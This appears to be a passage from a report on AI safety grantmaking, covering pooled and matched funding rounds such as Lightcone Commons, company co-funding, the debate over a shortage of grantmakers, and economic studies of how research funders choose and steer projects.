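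For example, suppose one donor is giving away $3 million and another $1 million. The larger donor wants a project to have $100,000, and the smaller one wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The rule makes a large difference to projects A and B. The fund has three times as much money as the donor, so it pays three quarters of whatever both of them want A to have. If the fund follows its own ranking until its money runs out, it wants A to have $0.615 million, and the donor pays only $0.154 million of that. The donor can then add its remaining $0.346 million to A's funding. The table shows how the projects fare in each case.

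| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| The fund gives alone | $0.571M | $0.929M |
| The donor gives A $0.5M, then the fund decides | $0.714M | $1.286M |
| The fund decides, then the donor gives A $0.5M | $1.071M | $0.929M |
| Both give together and split the bill | $0.962M | $1.038M |

By joining the round, the donor gets A most of what waiting would have achieved. Mowshowitz describes the mechanism more loosely, as everyone taking turns to give to their best remaining option. Turn-taking alone, with turns in proportion to budgets, would not protect the donor, because the fund would react to the donor's gifts as they arrived and A would again end with $0.714 million. The protection comes from the rule about splitting the bill.

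The fund could still cheat by pretending to want A to have only $0.286 million. It would then pay $0.214 million and leave the donor to cover the rest, and A would again end up with $0.714 million. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but says it would be obvious if they did. That seems plausible for evaluators, who usually explain their views to one another, but less so for a donor who ranks projects alone without explaining the ranking.

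### The first round

Habryka expected eight funders to give between $15 million and $25 million in the first round. The tentative list had $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. Two managed funds, the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals offered smaller sums. Tallinn would pay only if the others put in $10 million. This condition is another way to stop donors from waiting, because if one held back, the round could lose Tallinn's money as well.

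Applications for the first round of Lightcone Commons closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due two months later. The platform has since announced that the grants are decided. An outside estimate of what it would give in 2026 rose from $20 million in the summer to $45 million by November. Recommendations from the second round aren't due until January 2027, so the first round was probably much bigger than Habryka had expected.

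No donor can block another donor's grant. But if one changes its budget or ranking near the end, all the others may respond, and the round finishes only when everyone has approved their own final allocation. Habryka can remove a donor if these changes keep repeating without a settled result. Once the amounts are final, donors have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

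Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000. The platform takes 3 per cent. The evaluators' fee rewards them for winning donors' trust, whether or not the projects they recommend succeed.

The platform can also host managed funds. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, researchers can apply to an Epistemics Fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought, and their applications also automatically enter the main round. A donor with a particular interest can therefore run its own fund and still share costs with others.

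### What pooling does to a manager's authority

A programme manager with several donors should be able to survive the loss of one, but how much safer this makes the manager depends on who the donors are. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for more than 60 per cent of the money on Habryka's tentative list. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI, in which case a crash could reduce both fortunes at once. Caleb Parikh heads both the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and is also an evaluator on the platform, so the eight funders did not represent eight separate judgements.

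This independence usually makes funding slower. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. On Lightcone Commons, an applicant who just misses a deadline waits about five months for an answer. By comparison, Coefficient took six weeks to agree to Resolution's $160 million.

Funders working together can still decide quickly, particularly if one of them is clearly in charge. The Astralis Foundation ran a call of about $10 million on AI policy with Macroscopic in autumn 2026. It expected to make final decisions within eight weeks, according to its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

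Pooling may also make a programme less focused. A manager who wanted to spend a whole budget on test environments for interacting agents would have to persuade partners who care more about contracts or collusion. The joint call's four topics might be a compromise of this kind, since three partners each contributed a paper, or the partners may have agreed that the field needed all four, since the papers overlap. The Alignment Project is even broader, although AISI says it wanted many disciplines from the start. Neither case shows that negotiation broadened a narrower plan, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

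A matching process largely avoids this because donors don't have to agree on a thesis. Lightcone's evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI. Each can back projects the other considers useless.

An evaluator can't easily build a DARPA-style portfolio of interdependent projects. Evaluators draw a separate curve for each application, and these curves can't show that the value of one project depends on another. Lightcone Commons asks organisations that submit several applications to make sure all of them could sensibly be funded together. An evaluator could perhaps persuade two teams that need each other's results to apply as one. After the grant, the platform gives evaluators no formal role in setting milestones or redirecting the research.

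Lightcone's direct grants restore some of the individual freedom lost in a shared round. A donor can give a trusted person a budget to spend without waiting for the round. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round then supports it, the first $10,000 of that support refills the budget. If the project gets nothing from the round, the budget stays smaller unless the donor tops it up. The grantmaker can act as quickly as a DARPA manager with a small sum, but has a reason to choose projects that the other evaluators will also like. That could discourage the unusual grants for which speed and personal judgement are most useful.

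### AI companies as partners

Pooling lets companies pay for outside research without choosing it themselves. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. A researcher who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model has less to fear from the company if a government institute runs the project and fifteen other partners back it.

A company that funds research alone has more influence over how researchers work than one that joins a pooled fund. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company can start such a scheme without consulting anyone, and the credits may be what a small team needs. But researchers can spend them only on Tinker, the company's own service for training models, not on salaries or a rival's service.

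Companies contribute resources to joint calls that philanthropies usually can't. DIGIT reported at the launch of the Alignment Project that it offered grants and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Companies also know how people use their products, and they can tell researchers early on whether they would adopt a method.

The risks are greater when companies help to write the call. Google DeepMind and Google.org are two of the five partners in the call on interacting agents, and one of the call's three source papers came from Google DeepMind. Google also develops agents itself. Nothing in the four topics obviously protects Google, and the topic on control could produce uncomfortable findings. Still, a partner can influence a call by being unenthusiastic about a topic, and outsiders see only the final text. If company staff read the applications, they may also learn about unpublished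 ideas and promising people to hire.

AISI has a further difficulty because it needs the companies' cooperation for its own research. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and some of the companies that control those models now help fund its grants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new money to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning how far a country depends on foreign technology companies. AISI could reduce the pressure by taking company money several years in advance, keeping company staff out of the selection and publishing who judged the proposals.

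The AI Safety Fund kept more distance between the companies and the researchers while an outside manager, the Meridian Institute, ran it. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over as manager after the Packard Foundation and the other philanthropic donors had joined. Before paying into any managed fund that includes companies, a donor should therefore settle who would replace the manager and whether the donor could take back any remaining money.

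## Finding people able to run AI safety programmes

A donor who lets a fund's staff choose projects still depends on somebody finding good staff. Coefficient Giving has more money for AI safety than any other philanthropy, yet it has struggled to find them. When it offered Jake Mendel a job on its technical AI safety team in late 2024, it had no backup candidate.

### What the job requires

Mendel came from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel explains that the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, but most such people would rather stay in research. Knowing many researchers and what they are working on also helps, but people who do are usually settled in their jobs. Some strong researchers who apply turn out to be unsuitable.

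One reason may be that a grantmaker has to judge people as well as ideas, usually with too little information. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an applicant whose last project failed because they screamed at their staff, but who has since taken anger management training and seems to get on with a new team. Technical knowledge won't help the grantmaker decide whether to take the risk. Grantmakers also have to choose between experts who disagree, and deliver bad news clearly. Several grantmakers described grantees who were shocked to lose their funding because they hadn't understood earlier warnings.

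One person doesn't need all these skills. On large grants, Mendel often works with a generalist who checks things like whether the organisation has a healthy board. Coefficient Giving's May 2026 hiring round covered AI governance, biosecurity and bringing people into these fields, but not the technical team. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for the round, says applicants didn't need to be able to replicate a technical paper.

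For technical research, though, somebody has to know the subject. A colleague writes in a comment on Mendel's post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. The colleague knew these areas less well and would have written a weaker call for proposals, judged applications more slowly and found the grants harder to defend. So the number of technical grantmakers a funder needs depends on how many subjects it wants to cover as well as how much money it has.

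### How many grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The estimate was rough and took 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs raised the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

The nine large funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Divided among 30 to 60 people, that would be $30 million to $60 million each. The real figure is probably lower, because the total includes some money twice and funders have hired more staff since March.

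Coefficient's technical team was already in that range in 2025. Late in the year it had three grant investigators and expected to give over $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance team, predicts that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year and might direct more than $100 million. The advertisement for the same hiring round gives a lower figure, an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker. The advertisement also covers biosecurity, which may explain part of the difference.

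These amounts can also exaggerate what one person adds. A grantmaker who renews a large, established laboratory's funding can move tens of millions of dollars with a single grant, but a colleague would probably have renewed it anyway. A grantmaker who spends the same amount of time finding a founder for a $500,000 project will move far less money but may make more difference.

### The dispute over the shortage

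Muehlhauser published the post in May 2026 to attract applicants. He argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". Coefficient had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, and it often ends a hiring round with fewer recruits than it wanted.

Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, was puzzled because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses part-time recommenders, sometimes including him, who study applications for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too. If the job is too hard for temporary staff, he argued, SFF may be doing harm, and he wanted to know so that he could stop helping. He also named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million.

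Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient, or its next project may be worth funding but fall below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to check whether it now needs more. Other organisations were waiting for someone to study their request. More staff would help with the last two problems but wouldn't provide organisations with other donors.

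Muehlhauser's main reply was that SFF's recommenders do a different job. They judge the applications they receive, whereas new recruits to the governance team would probably work mostly on strategy and active grantmaking, which takes much more time and knowledge of the field.

Part-time recommenders can direct a lot of money, but somebody still has to check the recipients and keep the process running. SFF's 2026 round had twelve part-time recommenders and recommended $63 million in 115 grants, according to Manifund, or about $5 million per recommender. The company that runs the process lists ten people of its own, and its chief executive said in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions. SFF also withdrew one recommendation three days after announcing it, because of public statements by the recipient.

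Marcus Abramovitch, who leads a small fund on Manifund, doubted the shortage for a different reason. Abramovitch extrapolated from an earlier count to estimate that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety. With 50 grantmakers, that is 28 people each. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. The load should be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant, and renewals should take less time than new grants.

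A Coefficient grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to use. The grantmaker argued that much of the job is bringing people into the field, so the better comparison is with everyone who could work on AI safety if funded, and that renewals can also take time because grantmakers help with plans and hiring. Abramovitch was not persuaded. He replied that if there is plenty of money and too few good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

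The need for more grantmakers depends on whether they can create good projects, which neither ratio measures. Aaron Scher made this point in a later comment on Muehlhauser's post, in July. Scher thought the field had a lot of money and few strong applicants. In that case, hiring more grantmakers would make sense if active grantmaking worked well, but Scher had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that it did.

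Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of technical grantmakers had held back the organisation's giving. But when staff looked for grants they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. Recruits who could create projects might therefore have achieved much more than recruits who only judged applications. Coefficient has examples of staff creating successful projects but hasn't published how often such attempts fail, so an outsider can't tell how much good another recruit would do.

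### What happened to the applicants

In June an applicant posted a rejection email from the May round. Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications, and the applicant concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

The 1,500 applicants show that plenty of people want the job, but most of them may have been unsuitable. Coefficient wrote that successful candidates stood out for their earlier involvement in AI safety or biosecurity, their ideas for projects and their performance on a short assignment. The shortage is of people who meet the standard that Coefficient itself sets.

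Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but won't hire anyone who falls short of its standards, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Someone replied that it could hire more managers. Mendel had given a different reason in late 2025, saying that seriously lowering standards would do diffuse long-term harm, but accepted that Coefficient might be making the wrong trade-off.

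Coefficient hires some beginners. Muehlhauser named four people who had joined the governance team during or soon after university and moved "tons of money" within 18 months. According to a later commenter, all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. The team can take only a few such recruits at a time unless it also finds experienced people to manage them.

Coefficient doesn't seem to have published how many people it hired from the round. Manifund counted 43 people working on grants in Coefficient's AI teams on 1 November, up from about 30 in July. Some of this increase may come from a change in how Manifund classified staff, because its count of everyone working on grants at Coefficient rose from about 70 to 119, while Coefficient's total staff rose only from about 180 to 217.

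In July, Coefficient Giving was still recruiting grantmakers for US AI policy and offering $5,000 for a referral that led to a hire. By mid-October it listed no open posts, and on 1 November Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis listed none either. This is surprising because the field is said to be desperate for grantmakers. Perhaps they had filled their posts, or their managers were too busy training new recruits to hire more. The OpenAI Foundation was still advertising 15 jobs, including a programme officer for the safety of AI models.

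Funders also recruit from one another. Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. Hazell left Coefficient for Astralis. Such moves don't increase the number of grantmakers, though they may put people where they are more useful.

### Pay, status and leaving research

At Coefficient, starting pay in the May round ranged from $151,800 to $189,000 for the most junior grantmakers and from $257,000 to $319,500 for the most senior. That could be a large raise for a university researcher. But leading AI companies generally pay experienced researchers more and give them shares, which a philanthropy can't offer. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, an early employee's shares may be worth more than a grantmaker would earn in decades. Even the company that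 runs SFF's grant process has advertised for software engineers at $250,000 to $350,000, which is close to the starting pay of Coefficient's most senior grantmakers.

Researchers get credit for their published work, but much of a grantmaker's best work stays private, and one grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that a lot of it earns no "social credit". Employers outside AI safety may place little value on grantmaking experience. Praise is also hard to trust, because applicants may flatter a grantmaker in the hope of getting money.

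The job has its own attractions. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient points out that a board member learns how one organisation works from the inside, whereas a grantmaker can see ten at once. Mendel enjoys going to conferences and seeing talks by people who would not have been there without a grant.

Mendel doesn't expect to publish papers in the foreseeable future. Mendel still reads research and discusses it with leading scientists, but has less time for the technical details. A grantmaker's technical knowledge probably becomes more outdated over time because the methods change so fast. Someone who left research at the end of 2024 stopped running experiments before DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. They can learn from papers what such models do, but it is harder to learn how long an experiment on one takes or how often it fails for mundane reasons. A grantmaker needs to know both to judge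 a budget. A few years without publications can also make it difficult to return to a university.

### Combining grantmaking with research

Peter Hase has kept up some research alongside programme work. In July 2025, Hase announced two visiting posts, one at Schmidt Sciences supporting AI safety and interpretability and one with a research group at Stanford. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*, Hase is now a senior science associate at the foundation, working on its interpretability and Trustworthy AI programmes, and is still a visiting researcher at Stanford. Hase previously worked at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

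A programme manager who is still an active researcher can judge proposals from current experience of the same kind of research, but has less time for the programme and may know many of the applicants as colleagues or rivals. In a field as small as interpretability, a funder that doesn't let its expert review any applications from colleagues or rivals may lose much of the benefit of having an expert.

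Researchers can also make grants in their spare time. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants outside its main rounds, according to Manifund. Coefficient could probably find people for a similar scheme. One critic, who sent it a list of about ten promising candidates, wrote in a comment on Mendel's post that many of them would not leave their research or other jobs but would be interested in distributing a budget. Part-time grantmaking suits small grants better than a programme of interdependent projects, which needs someone to keep track of how they fit together.

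Outside reviewers are another source of part-time help, and both Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute already use them. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post called this the standard way to remove such a bottleneck, but said that truly independent AI experts might be hard to find. Reviewers save time mainly on judging proposals, so they would do little for a funder whose staff spend most of their time creating projects.

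### Fixed terms

Fixed terms, like those at DARPA, might attract researchers who would never leave research for good. A foundation could offer a researcher three years to run one programme, ideally after persuading their university to keep a post open for them. The foundation would get someone with recent research experience, and the researcher would lose less by accepting.

Schmidt Sciences is offering something similar, though for a shorter time. It plans to take up to three fellows in residence for 2027 at $160,000 each, with trustworthy AI and interpretability among its priority subjects. If the fellows help run grant programmes, the foundation could see whether they are good at it before offering them a longer job.

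Fixed terms also limit a funder's commitments if its money runs short. Chen asked people who knew AI safety funding how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person had got an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A crash could leave funders with more grantmakers than they needed. However, a manager on a fixed term may leave just when they know the field well, and their successor has to rebuild the same contacts.

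### Learning to make grants

Few courses teach AI safety grantmaking. Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, runs a more general philanthropy course, and the Astra Fellowship has included projects linked to grantmaking, according to 80,000 Hours. Renaissance Philanthropy's accelerator teaches scientists to design programmes but doesn't teach AI safety.

MATS offers more direct practice. Its fellows can work as junior grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team, where they help lead grant investigations and look into ideas for new organisations. They have about as much freedom as a new employee. Coefficient can watch them do the job for some time, so it should learn far more about them than it would from an interview. But Mendel and others on the team have to supervise the fellows, so training them takes time from people who are already too busy.

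Beginners could instead start with very small grants and receive larger budgets if they chose well, as Peter Slattery suggested in another comment on Muehlhauser's post. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, had made 1,276 by November, averaging about $7,200, according to Manifund. A beginner's mistakes would waste little money at that size. It would be hard to tell when someone is ready for more, since a person who is good at choosing $7,000 projects may never have had to judge whether a laboratory can spend $70 million well.

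## Evidence on directed and investigator-initiated research

Hiring more programme managers makes sense only if their decisions lead to better research than decisions by scientists or review panels would. No published study seems to have tested this in AI safety. The closest evidence comes from American biomedicine, defence and energy. It concerns three decisions, each of which a funder can keep or delegate: what to study, which projects to fund, and what to do with a project once it has started.

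### Why a funder can't just compare winners with losers

Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 100 and pays for all those that score at least 70. Three years later, the teams it funded have published an average of six useful papers each, and the teams it rejected have published two. The grants did not necessarily produce the four extra papers, because reviewers gave higher scores to better teams, which would have published more anyway. Economists call this selection bias, and it affects nearly every claim that a funder's grantees have done well.

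A regression discontinuity design avoids much of this bias by concentrating on proposals near the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, a team that scored 70 is probably very similar to one that scored 69, since a slightly more generous reviewer could have reversed the result. If teams just above the cutoff averaged 4.5 papers and teams just below it averaged 4, the grant probably added about half a paper. Researchers usually use scores further from the cutoff as well. They fit one trend to the unfunded teams' results and another to the funded teams', then measure the gap between the two trends at the cutoff.

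Comparing teams that scored just above and just below a funding cutoff mainly measures what a grant does for borderline teams, and it might do more or less for the best ones. The method also requires a funder that follows its scores. If a manager has good reasons to fund a proposal that scored 55 and reject one that scored 80, no clear cutoff separates winners from losers. Economists have therefore been able to study ordinary grant competitions more rigorously than the ARPA model.

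### Freedom for scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large medical charity, appoints scientists for about five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. An ordinary NIH grant supports a specific proposed project and is hard to renew without results.

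The study followed 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, along with 393 other scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Because there was no cutoff to exploit, the economists compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, giving more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records were most like the investigators'. They estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1 per cent in their field. The investigators also moved into new subjects more often and had more flops, meaning papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work. The increase in both highly cited papers and flops is what one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

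The institute's selectors may have spotted promise that did not yet show in researchers' publications, so selection bias may still explain some of the difference. An appointment also brings money and prestige. The study therefore supports the package of long-term funding, freedom and patience, but can't show how much each part contributed.

There is a theoretical reason to expect patience to matter. The National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E in 2017 drew on work by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, on how to reward research. Short contracts that pay for results and end after a failure can work well when researchers are improving a known method. When they are looking for a new method, most early attempts will fail, and such contracts will push them towards safe choices.

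*Funding Breakthrough Research*, by Azoulay and colleagues, explains why this evidence might not count against programme managers at an ARPA agency. The scientists have less freedom to explore, but the manager has more, and can back several risky approaches and drop the ones that fail without any single failure ending the programme. This works only if the agency tolerates failure in its managers as the institute does in its scientists.

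In AI safety, the study is most relevant to established researchers, who could use several years of unrestricted money to try something their colleagues doubt. It is less relevant to the recent graduates whom safety funders often support, because the institute chose people with outstanding records. The biologists also got plenty of feedback, first from their experiments and later from thousands of colleagues who decided whether to cite them. A researcher who spends five years on a theory of how to control AI systems far more capable than people may get no such feedback, and unrestricted funding is then riskier.

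### Topics chosen by the applicant

The US Air Force came close to running an experiment on whether the funder or the applicant should choose the topic. Through its part of a federal research programme for small companies, it had traditionally requested narrowly specified products, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. Government experts scored both kinds of application in the same way, and the money available determined the cutoff. Using this cutoff, *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of winning each kind of competition by regression discontinuity.

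The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of later getting an ordinary military contract by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17 per cent. It raised the chance of a later patent by 8.9 percentage points, compared with an average of about 11 per cent, and made venture capital investment more likely. Winning a specified competition improved none of these outcomes. Its only apparent benefit was a better chance of winning further awards from the same programme, and the statistical evidence for that is weak.

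The open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. The defence company Anduril won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. The size of Anduril's contracts can't explain the results, because the economists counted whether a company won a later contract, not the contract's value.

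The open competitions attracted younger companies, many from places like Silicon Valley, and these companies may have had more to gain from an award. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for a specified topic before applying to an open one. They found that an open award still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. They also ranked the specified topics by how much applicants' proposals differed from one another, and found that awards had a more positive effect on patents in the looser topics, where proposals varied more. Both results suggest that openness itself helps. But the economists calculate that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, unmeasured differences between the companies could explain about half of the advantage in contracts and venture capital.

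Their estimates also have wide margins of error. One of the economists worked for the Air Force, but the Air Force had run both systems and had no obvious reason to want its older one to look bad.

Howell and colleagues think the open competitions worked because the Air Force did not know what many companies had to offer. AI safety funders have a similar problem to some extent, since they know the existing safety groups well but probably know much less about cryptography, economics or control engineering. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project sought proposals from many disciplines and found economists with ideas that a funder's staff might not have thought to request.

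The comparison has limits, because no AI safety call is as narrow as a request for a replacement for silver paint. The $40 million call listed 21 areas that are closer to the looser Air Force topics, and the staff were willing to consider ideas outside those areas. A completely open safety call could go wrong in a way that the Air Force's did not. The Air Force encouraged companies to adapt technology they were already developing for private customers, but a safety funder that did the same might mostly receive proposals for research that AI companies would have paid for anyway. Naming a topic is most useful when the problem is important and nobody has a commercial reason to work on it.

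The Air Force also kept the decision about which projects to fund. The study is evidence for letting applicants suggest topics, but it has little bearing on whether a manager or a panel should choose the projects.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

A funder that names a topic has to persuade people to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH's calls on set topics to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies, comparing each call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work with the money on offer. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. Scientists were much more likely to respond to a call close to their existing work, as the American Economic Association notes in a summary.

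This supports the suspicion that calls mostly attract people who need to change their research little. But Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the grants on set topics, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder can therefore get good value from a call even if it changes few careers. The gain to science as a whole is smaller, since those scientists would presumably have done good work on something else. A safety funder may not mind this if it believes that AI safety is unusually neglected, because it then wants good researchers to move there from other subjects.

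Changing subject may be easier in AI than in biology. A biologist who does so may need new equipment, new animals and years of study. A machine learning researcher can often study a safety question with the same computers and much of the same code. But this is mostly true of experiments on models, and a mathematician moving into AI safety has far more to learn. Many recruits to a young field are students, who have no established line of research to give up. Funders could probably learn more from tracking what applicants worked on before and after a grant than from applying the NIH estimates directly.

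### How well reviewers predict results

The usual alternative to a manager's judgement is a panel's score, so the case for managers depends partly on how good the scores are. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The relationship held after they accounted for the scientists' earlier records, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding well-known scientists.

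Later research has found weaker evidence that peer-review scores predict results. Goldstein and Kearney review several of these studies in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). Fang and colleagues reanalysed Li and Agha's data and found that scores predicted results only for grants with the very best scores. Lauer and colleagues found no relationship between scores and results at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size.

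These findings can all be true. Reviewers may be able to pick out a few exceptional proposals and the clearly bad ones, but struggle to rank the many decent ones in between. The studies also cover only grants that NIH made. Nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced, so the studies can't show how well reviewers separate good proposals from bad.

Another problem is that reviewers disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 real NIH applications under conditions much like NIH's own. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more similar than two scores for different applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they were probably of similar quality. Reviewers would presumably agree more about a pool that included weak applications, but most funders have to choose among fairly similar proposals near their cutoff.

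Reviewers also seem to mark down unusual ideas. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to scientists at a medical school, so that who read which proposal could not explain the scores. The more novel proposals got lower scores. The reviewers may have been right, since many novel ideas fail, but a funder that wants a few big successes has reason to worry.

AI safety may have fewer qualified reviewers for each proposal than biomedicine, and many of them will be colleagues or competitors of the applicant. An NIH reviewer has seen decades of similar projects succeed or fail, while a reviewer judging a plan to detect deception inside an AI model has seen only a few years of them. Review scores are therefore likely to be noisier than in biomedicine, but the same lack of experience also weakens programme managers' judgement.

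### When managers overrule the reviewers

ARPA-E offers the best chance to compare directed and investigator-initiated research, because it collects reviewers' scores and then lets its programme directors override them. The 2017 National Academies assessment reported that about half of the agency's projects would not have been funded under a strict ranking by score. Goldstein and Kearney, who began their research as consultants to that assessment, later published a more detailed study of how the directors chose among 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

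The directors did pay some attention to the scores. The agency selected 31 per cent of proposals. If the scores had made no difference, about 69 per cent of the winners would have ranked outside the top 31 per cent by score, but only 55 per cent did. An extra point in a proposal's average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, raised its chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under a strict ranking.

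Directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly, and a very low score from another reviewer did little to hurt a proposal's chances. For example, they would tend to prefer a proposal scored 3, 3 and 5 to one scored 3, 3 and 3, and changing one of the first proposal's 3s to a 1 would tend to do it little harm. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that reviewers called "creative" than others with the same average score. But the word appeared in only 2 per cent of reviews, and it was one of fifteen that Goldstein and Kearney tested.

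Interviews with nine current and former staff suggest other reasons for departing from the ranking. Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They sometimes discounted reviewers who were working outside their speciality or were known to mark harshly. A director might also choose a lower-scoring proposal because it took a different approach from the rest of the programme.

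Goldstein and Kearney examined the outcomes of 165 completed projects worth $393 million. Three quarters had produced at least one publication, patent application or sign of commercial interest. Projects that directors had chosen despite a low average score did about as well as the others.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. After adjustment for factors such as budget and type of organisation, the rescued projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have led to a publication. The margin of error runs from roughly 20 points less likely to 9 points more, so a substantial disadvantage could easily have gone undetected. Projects with an unusually low minimum score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though one such result among fifteen comparisons could be chance. The most useful comparison would be with the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down,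 but ARPA-E never funded those.

The data also stop at the end of 2015, when the oldest projects were only about six years old. If managers are given discretion because one project in a hundred might transform an industry, a short-term average is the wrong measure of whether this works. Kearney is also an investor with a venture capital firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

A second National Academies review, published in August 2026, examined ARPA-E's longer-term results. Lowry reports in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* that companies that won the agency's awards later had more patents and more follow-on investment than unsuccessful applicants. Grist reports that the agency's $4 billion has led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and 1,400 patents, and that other companies tried to replicate the technology in about 40 per cent of cases.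 The review recommends tripling funding for the agency's programme for commercialising earlier projects.

These results are encouraging for the agency as a whole, but selection bias could also affect them. The directors are technical experts who try to pick the most promising applicants, and those companies might have done better anyway. The results also don't separate the effect of the directors' discretion from the effects of the money, the advice on reaching the market or the reputation that comes with an award.

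For AI safety funders, the ARPA-E research suggests that a manager can overrule reviewers without an obvious short-term loss, but it does not show that a manager can do without them. ARPA-E's directors typically had three outside opinions, and often used the written comments even when they disregarded the scores. The result would be less reassuring for Coefficient Giving, where a grantmaker may rely on their own reading of the technical case. Collecting a few written reviews would give grantmakers more information while leaving them their discretion. It would also slow decisions, and Coefficient values speed, so it is probably best suited to large grants that can wait a few weeks.

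### Changing and ending projects

Much less is known about what steering achieves. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal records to study projects after the agency had chosen them. Directors often changed projects, especially the timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance.

In practice, a change usually meant more time or money. The 165 completed projects in Goldstein and Kearney's later paper were planned to last 2.2 years on average but took 2.7. Their average budget rose from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. Directors were far more likely to end a project that had missed major milestones, but ending projects was a small part of what they did.

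The 2020 paper also compares projects whose budgets directors cut with others that ended up about the same size. For example, a project reduced from $3 million to $2 million would be compared with one that had a budget of $2 million from the start. The reduced projects were less likely to produce publications, patents or other short-term results. Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that directors could limit the losses from risky choices by withdrawing money from weaker projects.

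That is plausible, but a cut can also cause the poor results, for instance if a laboratory has to dismiss the scientist who was about to write the paper. The comparison also can't show whether a director's advice improved the surviving projects, because that would require a similar group of projects that were left alone. The evidence for steering is therefore mainly about stopping projects, and even that evidence is indirect.

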